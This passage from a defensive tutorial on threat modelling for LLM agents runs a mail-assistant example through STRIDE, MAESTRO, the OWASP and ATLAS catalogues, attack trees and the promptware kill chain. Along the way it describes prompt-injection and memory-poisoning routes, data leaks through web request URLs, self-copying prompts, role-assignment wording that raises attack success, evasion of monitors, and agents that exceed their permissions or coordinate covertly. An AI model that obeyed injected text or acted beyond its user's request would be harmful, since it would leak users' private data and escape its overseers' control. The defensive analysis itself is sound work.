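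The label matters because each type suggests a different defence. An analyst who chooses tampering may add a check that the email arrived unaltered, but a hostile email can pass that check. Spoofing suggests authenticating the sender, which doesn't help if the sender used their real name. Elevation of privilege is the most useful label here because it leads to limits on what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's message, and these can work even when the model obeys the text. A team that put the attack in another category could still choose the same defence, but if teams label the same attack differently, their counts of "tampering threats" would not be comparable.

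Analysts also adapt the categories to their task. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* leaves out denial of service because reading source code seldom reveals how a program behaves under load, and repudiation because audit logs were outside its scope. It splits tampering in two because the code that builds a prompt differs from the code that runs a tool, and a rule for finding flaws in one would miss flaws in the other. It also gives "privilege escalation" as an example under spoofing. These choices are reasonable for an audit of source code, but anyone who reuses the list needs to know that it omits two STRIDE categories.

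### Harm within the permissions

STRIDE has a more serious gap when an agent does damage with permissions it legitimately holds. Suppose the user asks the assistant to arrange a visit from the plumber, and the assistant also accepts a quote for twice the usual price. Nobody forged a message or altered any data. No private information leaked, the service stayed available, the log is complete, and the assistant had permission to send the acceptance email. An analyst could go through all six types without listing this threat.

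Kohnfelder and Garg recognised a similar gap in 1999. After the six types, their memo lists problems that software cannot fully address without policies and procedures. One is "privilege misuse", in which a user with administrative rights browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source. An agent that reads email from strangers and has permission to send email is in much the same position. Another is "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted supplier violates the user's privacy, for example by sending a profile to the supplier without confirmation. Kohnfelder and Garg asked product teams to state which of these problems they had left open and why.

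*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* classifies excessive agency as elevation of privilege. The memo's wording partly supports this, because it includes cases where an attacker has more privilege than anyone should have granted. That covers a stranger who exploits the assistant's broad permissions, but not the plumber's quote, where there was no attacker and the assistant did more than the user wanted.

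### What analysts missed before agents

Analysts also overlook threats in ordinary software. Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 final-year master's students in computer science as they applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. The students had about 50 pages of documentation, including diagrams of the software and 30 use cases, but no automated tool.

In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a version with no security mechanisms. In the third year, 16 more analysed a similar system that already had authentication and authorization, so the researchers could see whether the results held for a more developed design. The researchers measured how many valid threats the students found per hour, how many of the threats they reported were incorrect, and how many valid threats they missed.

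The study concluded that STRIDE is not difficult to learn or carry out, but that it takes a relatively long time and leaves many threats undetected. The participants were students, and experienced analysts might do better. The study also had no comparison group that used another method, so it doesn't show whether STRIDE was responsible for the omissions. Still, a threat missing from an agent's threat model is weak evidence that STRIDE is unsuitable for agents, because the same analysts might have missed a comparable threat in a newspaper's website.

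### Three newer methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested whether methods designed for AI systems do better. A literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, of which they kept eight and chose three methods aimed at generative AI:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and gives a list of STRIDE threats for each group.
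- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets, such as prompts and pretrained models, to the diagram and uses outside databases of known attacks to automate part of the search.

Plain STRIDE was not one of the three, so the results don't show how it would have performed.

The researchers applied all three to the software that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. By their count, a language model assists three of the software's ten processes, but they analyzed four: reading PDF attachments, processing validated emails, preparing customer records and generating reports. Of the system's 27 data flows, they examined only those into and out of these four processes.

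The comparison used the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. One of its ten risks, weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings (numerical representations of text used for search), did not apply to this system. Of the other nine, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each identified four, and the AI-as-a-Service framework identified three.

All three methods found sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption, where an attacker causes excessive use of a costly model. Only ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found prompt injection. All three missed excessive agency, improper output handling, supply-chain vulnerabilities, system prompt leakage, and misinformation. They missed supply-chain vulnerabilities because none of them has a symbol or threat list for third-party machine-learning libraries or container images (ready-to-run software packages), even though this company relies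 on a model from an outside provider.

The method that missed prompt injection was the one closest to STRIDE, but this result depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to the OWASP list. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes a threat close to prompt injection called "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates outside inputs to change a model's behaviour. The researchers left a category unmatched whenever the correspondence was unclear, and this cautious rule may have understated the methods' coverage.

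Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven dimensions, including usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every dimension, probably because it was the only method with a software tool. ADMIn scored lower for effectiveness, perhaps because much of it concerns attacks on models and the company does not develop its own. All three scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Participants wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing system.

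The developers had read a report of the results but had not applied the methods themselves, so their effort ratings are only expectations. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues present their single case as exploratory. The three methods all date from 2024, so the results don't cover the newer proposals below. The researchers suggest that new methods should show where a model's mistakes could spread and who is responsible for checking them.

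### Adding a category for agents

The most direct way to address STRIDE's gaps is to add a category. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and reasoning subversion (interference with how the agent reaches a decision). An analyst who works through all seven categories will at least consider these threats, and no longer has to decide whether prompt injection counts as tampering.

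The new letter, A, groups threats by the kind of system they affect, whereas each of the original six corresponds to a security property. An analyst who writes "A" beside the mail assistant still has to work out whether the danger is a leaked message or an altered memory file, and so may need the original letters too.

ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several vision-language models examine a diagram and list threats, and another language model combines their lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the vision-language models on about 1,200 automatically generated records. Before this training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, but afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls.

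This shows that the model learned to use the new categories, but Bandara and colleagues do not report how many threats it finds or misses compared with an expert's list. Their training curves also show signs of overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training examples better than new ones. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt's wording, spacing or line breaks could change how well models classified threats with STRIDE. A team that uses such a tool should therefore run it more than once and record the exact prompt.

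### Reinterpreting the six letters

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep six letters but change their meanings. (Mauri and Damiani used the name STRIDE-AI for a different method in 2021.)

| Original type | Meaning in STRIDE-AI (2026) |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model service |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model |
| Repudiation | Losing the record of where an output came from |
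| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting costly computing resources |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training |

Analysts who know STRIDE can learn this version quickly, and it adds attacks on training data that the original examples don't mention. But a team would have to use the new meanings in addition to the original ones, because replacing them would leave out threats that matter to an agent. The mail assistant is most likely to disclose a private message from the inbox, which has nothing to do with training data. An assistant can also misuse its permission to send mail without producing any text that its safety training prohibits.

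Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a test chatbot that read customer emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories and ran each three times, for 150 interactions. Two reviewers judged 80% of the interactions to be successful attacks. That share fell to 15% after the researchers removed markup from retrieved documents and put delimiters around the emails.

These figures show how the two defences performed on one small model, Llama-3-8b. They provide little evidence about the threat modeling method, because the researchers did not compare it with ordinary STRIDE or with an analyst working without a framework. The percentages for individual categories must also be approximate, because each category had 30 interactions and the 85% attack success rate reported for one of them would mean 25.5 successful attacks.

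### Dividing the system into layers

MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome, starts from parts of the system instead of types of harm. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it doesn't address adversarial machine learning, unpredictable decisions or the effects of several agents interacting. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The mail assistant would fit into these layers roughly as follows.

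| Layer | Part of the mail assistant | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden backdoor changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Inbox, fetched pages and memory file | Someone poisons stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Harness | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Computer that runs the harness | An attacker takes over the machine |
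| 5. Evaluation and observability | Traces and test results | Logs expose private mail |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permission rules and monitoring | An attacker evades a security monitor |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, outside services and other agents | Someone manipulates the assistant's goal |

Layer 6 applies across all the others. The layers include things that a small diagram tends to leave out, such as software libraries and logs. They would have prompted an analyst to consider the supply chain, which all three methods in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study missed.

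Dividing a system into layers does not remove disagreements about how to classify a threat. Bishop Fox's article first places the flight-booking agent's excessive privileges under layer 6. Later, in a more detailed discussion of the same example, it classifies them as a layer 4 issue and also as tampering under STRIDE. An indirect injection against the mail assistant would be at least as hard to place, since the hostile text arrives through layer 2, affects the model in layer 1 and causes an action through the harness in layer 3.

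The published lists also have gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes threats missing from the OWASP guide, which applies MAESTRO to systems with several agents. They include agents developing covert ways to coordinate and an agent confusing messages from agents with different roles. This confusion could affect an agent that checks other agents' work and has to keep their messages apart on a shared message board.

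### Dropping the assumption of fixed roles

According to Bishop Fox, STRIDE still applies to AI systems, but AI breaks "the idea that systems have fixed roles." A conventional diagram assigns each part one of the four element types, but an agent can act as all four. The mail assistant processes requests, keeps information in its context, carries data between websites and the inbox, and acts in the user's name. It may be a trusted insider to one part of the system and a potential attacker to another.

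Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE for the overall system and MAESTRO for a closer look at the AI components. It also reports that some organisations treat their own agents as potential insider threats, asking what a malicious employee could do with all of the agent's valid permissions. Asking this does bring up the plumber's quote, because an employee with access to the mailbox could accept a bad offer without breaking into anything.

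The approach requires no new notation and helps with the gap left by STRIDE's six categories, but an analyst who imagines a malicious employee may overlook mistakes that no employee would make. Bishop Fox partly addresses this by including errors by legitimate users in its example. An employee might enter a date in the wrong regional format, or the agent might book a flight to the wrong San Jose. Bishop Fox, a consultancy that sells threat modeling, supports its method with this worked example but does not measure whether analysts who follow the method find more threats.

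### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

With STRIDE, analysts start from broad types of harm and think of specific attacks themselves, while catalogues list the attacks for them. OWASP's agentic Top 10, part of its Agentic Security Initiative, ranks ten risks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes these risks along with incidents from real products. Most of the risks have a counterpart in the mail assistant.

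| OWASP agentic risk | Possible form in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email diverts the assistant from the user's request |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The assistant uses its email tool to send private messages to a stranger |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker benefits from the assistant's access to the whole mailbox |
| ASI04 Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities | An update to the harness contains hostile code |
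| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | None, unless the assistant can run code |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note about invoices affects later sessions |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | None, while there is only one agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A hostile message spreads to assistants that read the user's emails |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | The user approves a harmful email because the assistant presents it confidently |
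| ASI10 Rogue agents | The assistant pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

ASI02, ASI09 and ASI10 include harm that an agent can do with legitimate permissions, for which STRIDE has no category. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case of tool misuse in which Amazon's coding assistant ran destructive commands after a malicious extension turned on automatic approval for every tool.

References to OWASP's separate list for language-model applications need to give the edition as well as the number, because the same number can refer to unrelated risks in different editions. In the older edition that *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* uses, LLM07 is insecure plugin design and LLM08 is excessive agency. In the 2025 edition that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues use, LLM07 is system prompt leakage and excessive agency is LLM06.

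The MITRE Corporation's ATLAS is a larger catalogue that organises attacks by what the attacker is trying to do. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as having 14 tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration (getting data out of a system), each with techniques, case studies and countermeasures. A release in spring 2025 added 19 techniques, including ways to plant hostile text in documents that a model retrieves. One case study covers Morris II, a prompt that makes an agent pass it on to other agents. Because ATLAS follows an attacker's progress, it is also useful for working out how separate threats could combine.

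A catalogue can't show which of its attacks apply to a particular design, and it contains only attacks that someone has already described. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) combines catalogues with STRIDE. It first applies STRIDE to every element in the diagram of a healthcare assistant, so that none is missed. It then builds a list of attacks from ATLAS, OWASP's list for language-model applications and conventional threats to computer infrastructure, and assigns these attacks to eight boundaries in the system. The catalogues name specific attacks, such as prompt injection, that analysts using STRIDE alone would have to think of themselves.

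### Scoring sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to measure how much guidance existing frameworks give on multi-agent systems. They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. A generative AI model then proposed about 1,700 threats, and a professional with a certification in agentic AI reviewed them. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories.

The researchers scored 16 frameworks on every threat. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific countermeasure. They counted a threat as covered if it scored at least 2. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which includes MAESTRO and the agentic Top 10, came first with 65.3%. An AI toolkit from the US Department of Defense and ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework for business agents, each reached 62.2%, and MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%. The lowest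 score was 6.2%.

OWASP's figure corresponds to 126 of the 193 threats, but only 28 of those received a score of 3. For the other 98, the guidance was moderate or indirect, so a team following it would still have to design many of the countermeasures itself.

According to the paper's abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category. That cannot be right if coverage has the same meaning throughout, because a framework that covered half or less of every category could not cover 65.3% of the whole list. The individual scores may be unaffected, but the abstract is not a reliable summary of the results.

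The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, the tendency of an agent to behave differently on different runs, with an average of 1.231, and next lowest on data leakage, with 1.340. The low score for non-determinism is plausible because most security guidance is written for systems that respond the same way to the same input. A team using these frameworks would need its own plan for repeated testing.

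The rankings are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. A model generated the initial threats and one expert reviewed them, so another model or reviewer could have produced a different list. The overall scores also depend on how finely the researchers divided each subject. Non-determinism accounts for 34 threats and injection for only seven, so excellent advice on prompt injection adds little to a framework's overall score. Every framework scored 1 on the same five threats, but one of these is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a miscellaneous category for which specific guidance is hardly possible.

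The 16 frameworks, which don't include STRIDE, also serve different purposes. Some catalogue attacks, while others, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, set out how an organisation should manage risk. The scores can help a team decide where to look for countermeasures, but they don't show which method would help it find the most threats in its own design. To test that, researchers would have to give several teams the same agent and different methods, then compare the threats each team found with an independently prepared list.

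## Chaining threats into attacks: attack trees and kill chains

Most attacks on an agent need several things to go wrong. For private mail to leave the mail assistant, a stranger's text has to reach the model, the model has to act on it, and the harness has to send the message. A list of threats records these steps as separate entries. An attack tree shows how they combine, so an analyst can estimate the cost or likelihood of the whole attack.

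### Goals, steps and values

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) explains the method with a physical safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are the ways to reach it, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. The analyst breaks each of these down until the steps need no more detail, and these final steps are the leaves. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of those below an AND node. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it.

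The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upwards. With cost as the value, an AND node costs the sum of its children and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. Suppose that writing text the mail assistant will obey costs $500, sending it costs $1, and bribing an employee of the mail provider costs $20,000. (These and all later figures for the mail assistant are invented.) The injection costs $500 + $1 = $501, and the goal costs min($501, $20,000) = $501.

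A tree also shows how much a defence is worth. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack on the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. A higher salary for the person who knows the combination might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000. But the cheapest attack would then cost only $60,000, because the attacker could threaten that person instead.

Schneier mentions probability as another possible value but gives no rule for it. If the steps are independent, the usual rules are:

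AND: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The OR rule assumes that the attacker tries every option and fails only if all of them fail, so it multiplies the options' chances of failure. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack-tree variants, also describes an attacker who tries only the option most likely to succeed, so the OR node takes the highest value among its children. The survey describes this as more realistic in most situations. That is probably true for burglars, but a stranger can easily email an agent many times, so the rule that assumes the attacker tries everything is safer here.

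### What a tree means

Two analysts can draw different trees for the same attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, define when such trees are equivalent. They treat an attack as a collection of leaves, in which the same leaf may occur more than once, and a tree as a set of attacks. The set for each node follows from its children:

- A leaf has one attack, which consists of that leaf alone.
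- An OR node has all the attacks of all its children.
- An AND node has every attack that an analyst can form by taking one attack from each child and merging them.

Two trees are equivalent if their top nodes have the same set. An analyst can therefore replace "a and (b or c)" with "(a and b) or (a and c)" without changing the tree's meaning.

The values should not change either. Mauw and Oostdijk show that this holds if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as it does for cost: a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c). The cost of defending against every attack doesn't meet this condition. Suppose step a costs $3 to block and steps b and c cost $5 each. In the compact tree, the defender blocks a for $3. In the expanded tree, the same calculation counts that $3 once for each branch and gives $6.

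The probability rules above have this problem too. If a, b and c each have a probability of 0.5, the compact tree gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, while the expanded tree gives 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. The correct value is 0.375. The expanded tree contains a twice, and the formula treats the two copies as independent events.

When branches share a leaf, the diagram is no longer strictly a tree, and working upwards from the leaves can give wrong answers. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that working upwards still gives the right answer if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. This is true of the minimum skill an attacker needs, for which AND takes the highest value and OR the lowest. It isn't true of cost or probability, so an analyst who uses those should arrange the tree so that each leaf appears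 once, where possible.

### A tree for the mail assistant

Let the goal be "private mail reaches an outsider". The simplest attack is an AND node with three leaves.

| Leaf | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The assistant reads the injected text | 0.9 |
| The model obeys it | 0.02 |
| The send tool accepts an unknown recipient | 0.5 |

One email succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.009, or slightly less than 1%. If the attacker makes k independent attempts, each with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

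1 − (1 − p)^k

For 100 emails this is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%.

If the harness sends mail only to addresses on an approved list, and this allow-list fails 1% of the time, the probability at the third leaf falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The chance per email then falls to 0.00018, and the chance over 100 emails to about 1.8%. Without the allow-list, training the model to obey a tenth as often would leave a chance of about 8.6% over 100 emails. A team can use the tree to compare such different defences if its estimates for the leaves are reasonable.

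The repeat-attempt formula also requires the attempts to be independent. If the 0.5 expresses the assessor's doubt about whether the harness checks recipients at all, then either every message passes or none does, and the chance of a leak over 100 emails is 0.5 × (1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰), or about 42%. Or the attacker might send the same text 100 times to a model that always reacts to it in the same way. If there is a 2% chance that the model obeys this text, the chance of a leak is only about 2%. The leaf values are the same in all these cases, so an assessor also has to record what can vary between attempts.

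An attacker can also go through the memory file. A hostile email might lead the assistant to save a false note, which a later session then follows. Both routes need the assistant to read the email and the send tool to accept the recipient, so the tree lists those leaves once:

- **Private mail reaches an outsider (AND)**
  - The assistant reads the injected text: 0.9
  - The text causes an attempt to send private mail (OR)
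    - The model obeys at once: 0.02
    - The text works through memory (AND)
      - The assistant saves a false note: 0.01
      - A later session follows the note: 0.2
  - The send tool accepts an unknown recipient: 0.5

The memory branch has a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the OR node's probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.022. The goal's probability rises from 0.009 to about 0.0099 per email, and from 60% to 63% over 100 emails. With the allow-list, the goal's probability over 100 emails is about 2%, because both routes end at the send tool.

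An attacker has good reason to try both routes. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) points out that a second route adds to the expected damage when each works only some of the time, though it is often a waste of money if the first is certain to work.

### Loops through memory

The memory branch above gives the false note only one chance to work, but in practice the note stays in the file. If 20 later sessions read it, and each has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of leaking mail, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This raises the probability of a leak through memory from 0.0009 to 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.88 ≈ 0.008 per email, almost as high as the 0.009 for the direct route.

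The assistant may also copy the false note into a new note, which it later reads and copies again, creating a cycle. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition forbids such cycles. An analyst can draw a separate copy of the branch for each session, but then has to decide how many sessions to include. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020), which covers diagrams with cycles, warns that multiplying probabilities in them gives only an approximation.

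Memory also makes the order of steps matter, since a session can't follow a note that the assistant hasn't saved. A plain AND node doesn't specify an order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) adds a node whose children must succeed in sequence. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also use this node, but in 2022 they left efficient calculation as an open problem for diagrams with both ordered steps and shared leaves.

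### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the harness asks the same model to review each outgoing message, and tests show that the review misses 10% of hostile ones. Multiplying gives 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 for the chance that the model obeys an injection and then approves the result. But a text that fooled the model once may well fool it again. The correct rule for two dependent events is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

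If the review misses 80% of the messages that come from successful injections, the result is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, eight times the first estimate. To measure this miss rate, a team has to test the review on messages that the model wrote while following an attacker's instructions.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) handles such cases by adding a common parent, a node for the cause that several events share. Here that cause might be "the text is of a kind this model fails to recognise". *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a defence that requires several agents to agree before an action goes ahead is still vulnerable to correlated failures. An allow-list in ordinary code is less likely to fail for the same reason as the model, although an attacker could still get past both by persuading the user to approve a new address.

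### Missing leaves

Schneier acknowledges that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack" and advises analysts to have someone else look for additions, over several months if necessary. The tree above covers only email and omits a serious attack, in which the assistant discloses private mail in the address of a web page it requests. The allow-list does not prevent this. If the assistant reads the text with probability 0.9, the model obeys with probability 0.02 and no check applies to web requests, the attack succeeds with probability 0.018 per email. The probability of at least one success over 100 emails is 84%, compared with the 2% that the tree gives for the assistant with an allow-list.

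Adding a branch to an OR node can never lower the probability of the goal. An incomplete tree therefore gives at best a lower limit on that probability, even if every leaf value is correct. Going back to the 16 paths in the data-flow diagram would have revealed the web request, but not a part that the diagram omits.

### Leaf values that depend on the attack

The attacker's choices also change the leaf values. Suppose after 50 failed emails the attacker finds wording that raises the chance that the agent obeys from 0.02 to 0.2. The probability that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is then above 99%, instead of the 60% the formula gives for a fixed value.

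*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) shows that a leaf's probability also depends on where in a run the hostile text arrives. Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios, four in each of five categories: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising privileges and deleting data. Each scenario had a legitimate task that an agent could complete with three tool calls, and Rashidi simulated all tool outputs. The hostile text was in the output of one tool, whose position in the sequence is the injection depth. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool call that performs an action.

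These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 20 trials at each depth.

| Injection depth | Agent reached the text | Agent followed it after reaching it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Rashidi's attack success rate is the probability that the agent reaches the text multiplied by the probability that it then follows the text, which is an AND node with two leaves. Most of the drop between depths 1 and 2 comes from the first leaf, because the agent stopped when it could answer the user after one tool call and never saw the text in the second tool's output. No task needed more than three calls, so the zeros at depths 4 and 5 are weak evidence about agents with longer tasks.

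The agent also followed the text less often at greater depth. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may make an instruction seem less relevant, or that tasks with more steps may differ in other ways. Only seven trials reached the text at depth 2 and seven at depth 3, which is too few to settle this. The overall rates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78% at depth 1.

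Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 0% success rate at every depth. At depth 1, the model made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 trials, so it couldn't have read the hostile text. In the other 11, it called a tool but didn't follow the text. Rashidi predicts that the attack success rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% in a product that forced the model to use tools. The 11 trials with tool calls don't support that prediction, though they are too few to rule out an occasional successful attack.

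Wording also mattered. At depth 1, a plain instruction succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 5 of 20 trials, while text that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15. Rashidi reports no statistically significant differences, but compared each wording only with an authoritative-sounding version that succeeded in 12. Using the same test to compare the plain instruction with the role assignment gives p ≈ 0.004. An attacker who chooses the wording can therefore change the value of the "obeys" leaf considerably.

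Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool's output, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. This would help against an attacker who always targets that output. But in the file-leaking scenarios, attacks at depth 2 succeeded in three of four trials, and an attacker who knew about the defence would move the attack text to that depth.

For the mail assistant, the step "the assistant reads the injected text" therefore needs a separate probability estimate for each kind of task. If the user asks for a summary of new mail, 0.9 may be reasonable. If the text is on a website that the assistant visits only when the plumber's email omits the opening hours, the probability might be 0.35, which would lower the chance of success over 100 attempts from 60% to about 30%.

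### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into stages, so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues propose a seven-stage kill chain for "promptware", their name for prompts that work like malware by exploiting an application's language model.

| Stage | What happens | Possible form in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context window | The assistant opens a stranger's email |
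| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's training or instructions | The model ignores a rule against forwarding bank mail |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out what it can reach | The assistant looks for valuable messages |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one run | It stays in the inbox or enters the memory file |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker | A saved note sends the assistant to a web page for updates |
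| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | The assistant copies the text into outgoing mail |
| Action on objective | The attacker achieves the goal | Private mail reaches the outsider |

Some of these terms have unusual meanings here. Reconnaissance usually comes before the break-in in conventional attacks, but here the prompt makes the model do it afterwards. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. It doesn't have to involve new access rights. An attacker can skip this stage by requesting something the model would do anyway, such as forwarding an email.

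Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. Hostile text in an inbox works again only if the assistant retrieves that email, whereas hostile text in a memory that the harness loads into every session needs no retrieval. In the mail assistant's tree, these would be separate branches with different probabilities.

A shorter essay, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), applies the stages to Morris II, the self-copying prompt from the ATLAS case study. The hostile text arrived in an email, used role-play to get the model to comply, and remained in the mailbox. When the user later asked the assistant to draft a message, the assistant included private data and a copy of the hostile text. The user sent the message, which infected the recipient's assistant. The demonstration did not include reconnaissance or command and control.

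Brodt and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. By the paper's detailed count, 22 went through at least four stages and none through more than five. (The abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction "at least fifteen".) None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025–2026. They conclude that attacks have steadily grown more complex. That is plausible, but the sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and only three are from 2023. The stage counts also depend on how the stages are defined. For example, a hostile email counts as persistent if it stays where the assistant may retrieve it, so an attack can gain a stage without extra effort from the attacker.

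The kill chain gives an analyst a sequence of steps to look for, including later stages that are easy to forget when drawing an attack tree. For example, an analyst who asks about lateral movement will notice that the assistant's outgoing mail could carry the attack to its recipients. The kill chain doesn't provide a way to show alternative sequences or calculate their combined probability. To do that, the analyst has to turn each possible sequence into a branch of the tree.

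Schneier and colleagues advise defenders to assume that initial access will happen and to break the chain later. The attack tree helps defenders choose which later stage to target. Clearing the memory file after every session would block the memory branch, but the direct route would still work. Limiting who can receive mail would affect both branches. Brodt and colleagues also list defences for particular stages, such as asking the user to approve memory writes or comparing incoming and outgoing messages to detect self-copying text.

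### Building trees from scenarios

Security consultant Christian Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to find attacks to put in an attack tree, including those that STRIDE misses when an analyst checks one element at a time. Its example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything.

Christian Schneider's method has eight steps in three phases. In the discovery phase, a team:

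1. Maps the system to five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents.
2. Lists the places in each zone where an attacker could introduce hostile content.
3. Follows a concrete attack from each entry point through the zones.

The team then formalizes the results:

4. It turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees.
5. It labels each node with a risk from OWASP's agentic Top 10.
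6. It uses those labels to find controls, with the help of a published mapping to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.

Validation consists of two steps:

7. The team asks what happens if each control fails, if someone has configured it wrongly, or if the attacker knows about it.
8. It checks whether any session combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

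Christian Schneider recommends that the top of the tree be a sentence naming an attacker, a goal and an impact. For the mail assistant, it could be: "As a stranger who knows the user's address, I want the assistant to send me the bank's messages, so that I can impersonate the user." This is easier to break down than "the attacker compromises the agent", and it specifies whose skills and budget the leaf values should reflect.

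His worked example is a coding assistant that uses MCP to connect to outside tools. To steal a developer's credentials, an attacker needs the developer to install a malicious tool server, hostile instructions to reach the agent, the server to have access to the credentials, and the agent to have a way to contact the attacker's computer. These four conditions form an AND node. The second has an OR node under it, because the instructions may be in the tool's description from the start or arrive through a change made after the developer has approved the tool.

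The seventh step reveals a weakness in one of this tree's controls. The harness can store a cryptographic hash of the approved tool description, a short code that changes if the description does, and ask for fresh approval when the hash no longer matches. This check misses a server that changes what the tool does without changing its description, so the limits on credentials and network access also have to hold.

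Christian Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority node. Two checks by the same model would not count as independent if the same text could defeat both. He also warns against deriving controls from a certification standard alone. For example, he found no requirement in the July 2026 release of AIUC-1 for a kill switch that stops a compromised agent, so a team that needs one has to justify it from the attack tree.

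Christian Schneider, a practitioner, illustrates the method with constructed scenarios and sells assessments that use it. He cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which users found attack-defence trees understandable and useful, but the study isn't evidence that teams using his method find more attacks.

The mail assistant fails the eighth step in any session where it opens the inbox, because reading and sending mail are enough to give it all three properties. Blocking only the send tool would not remove any of the three, because the assistant could still request web pages.

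## Checking what a design guarantees

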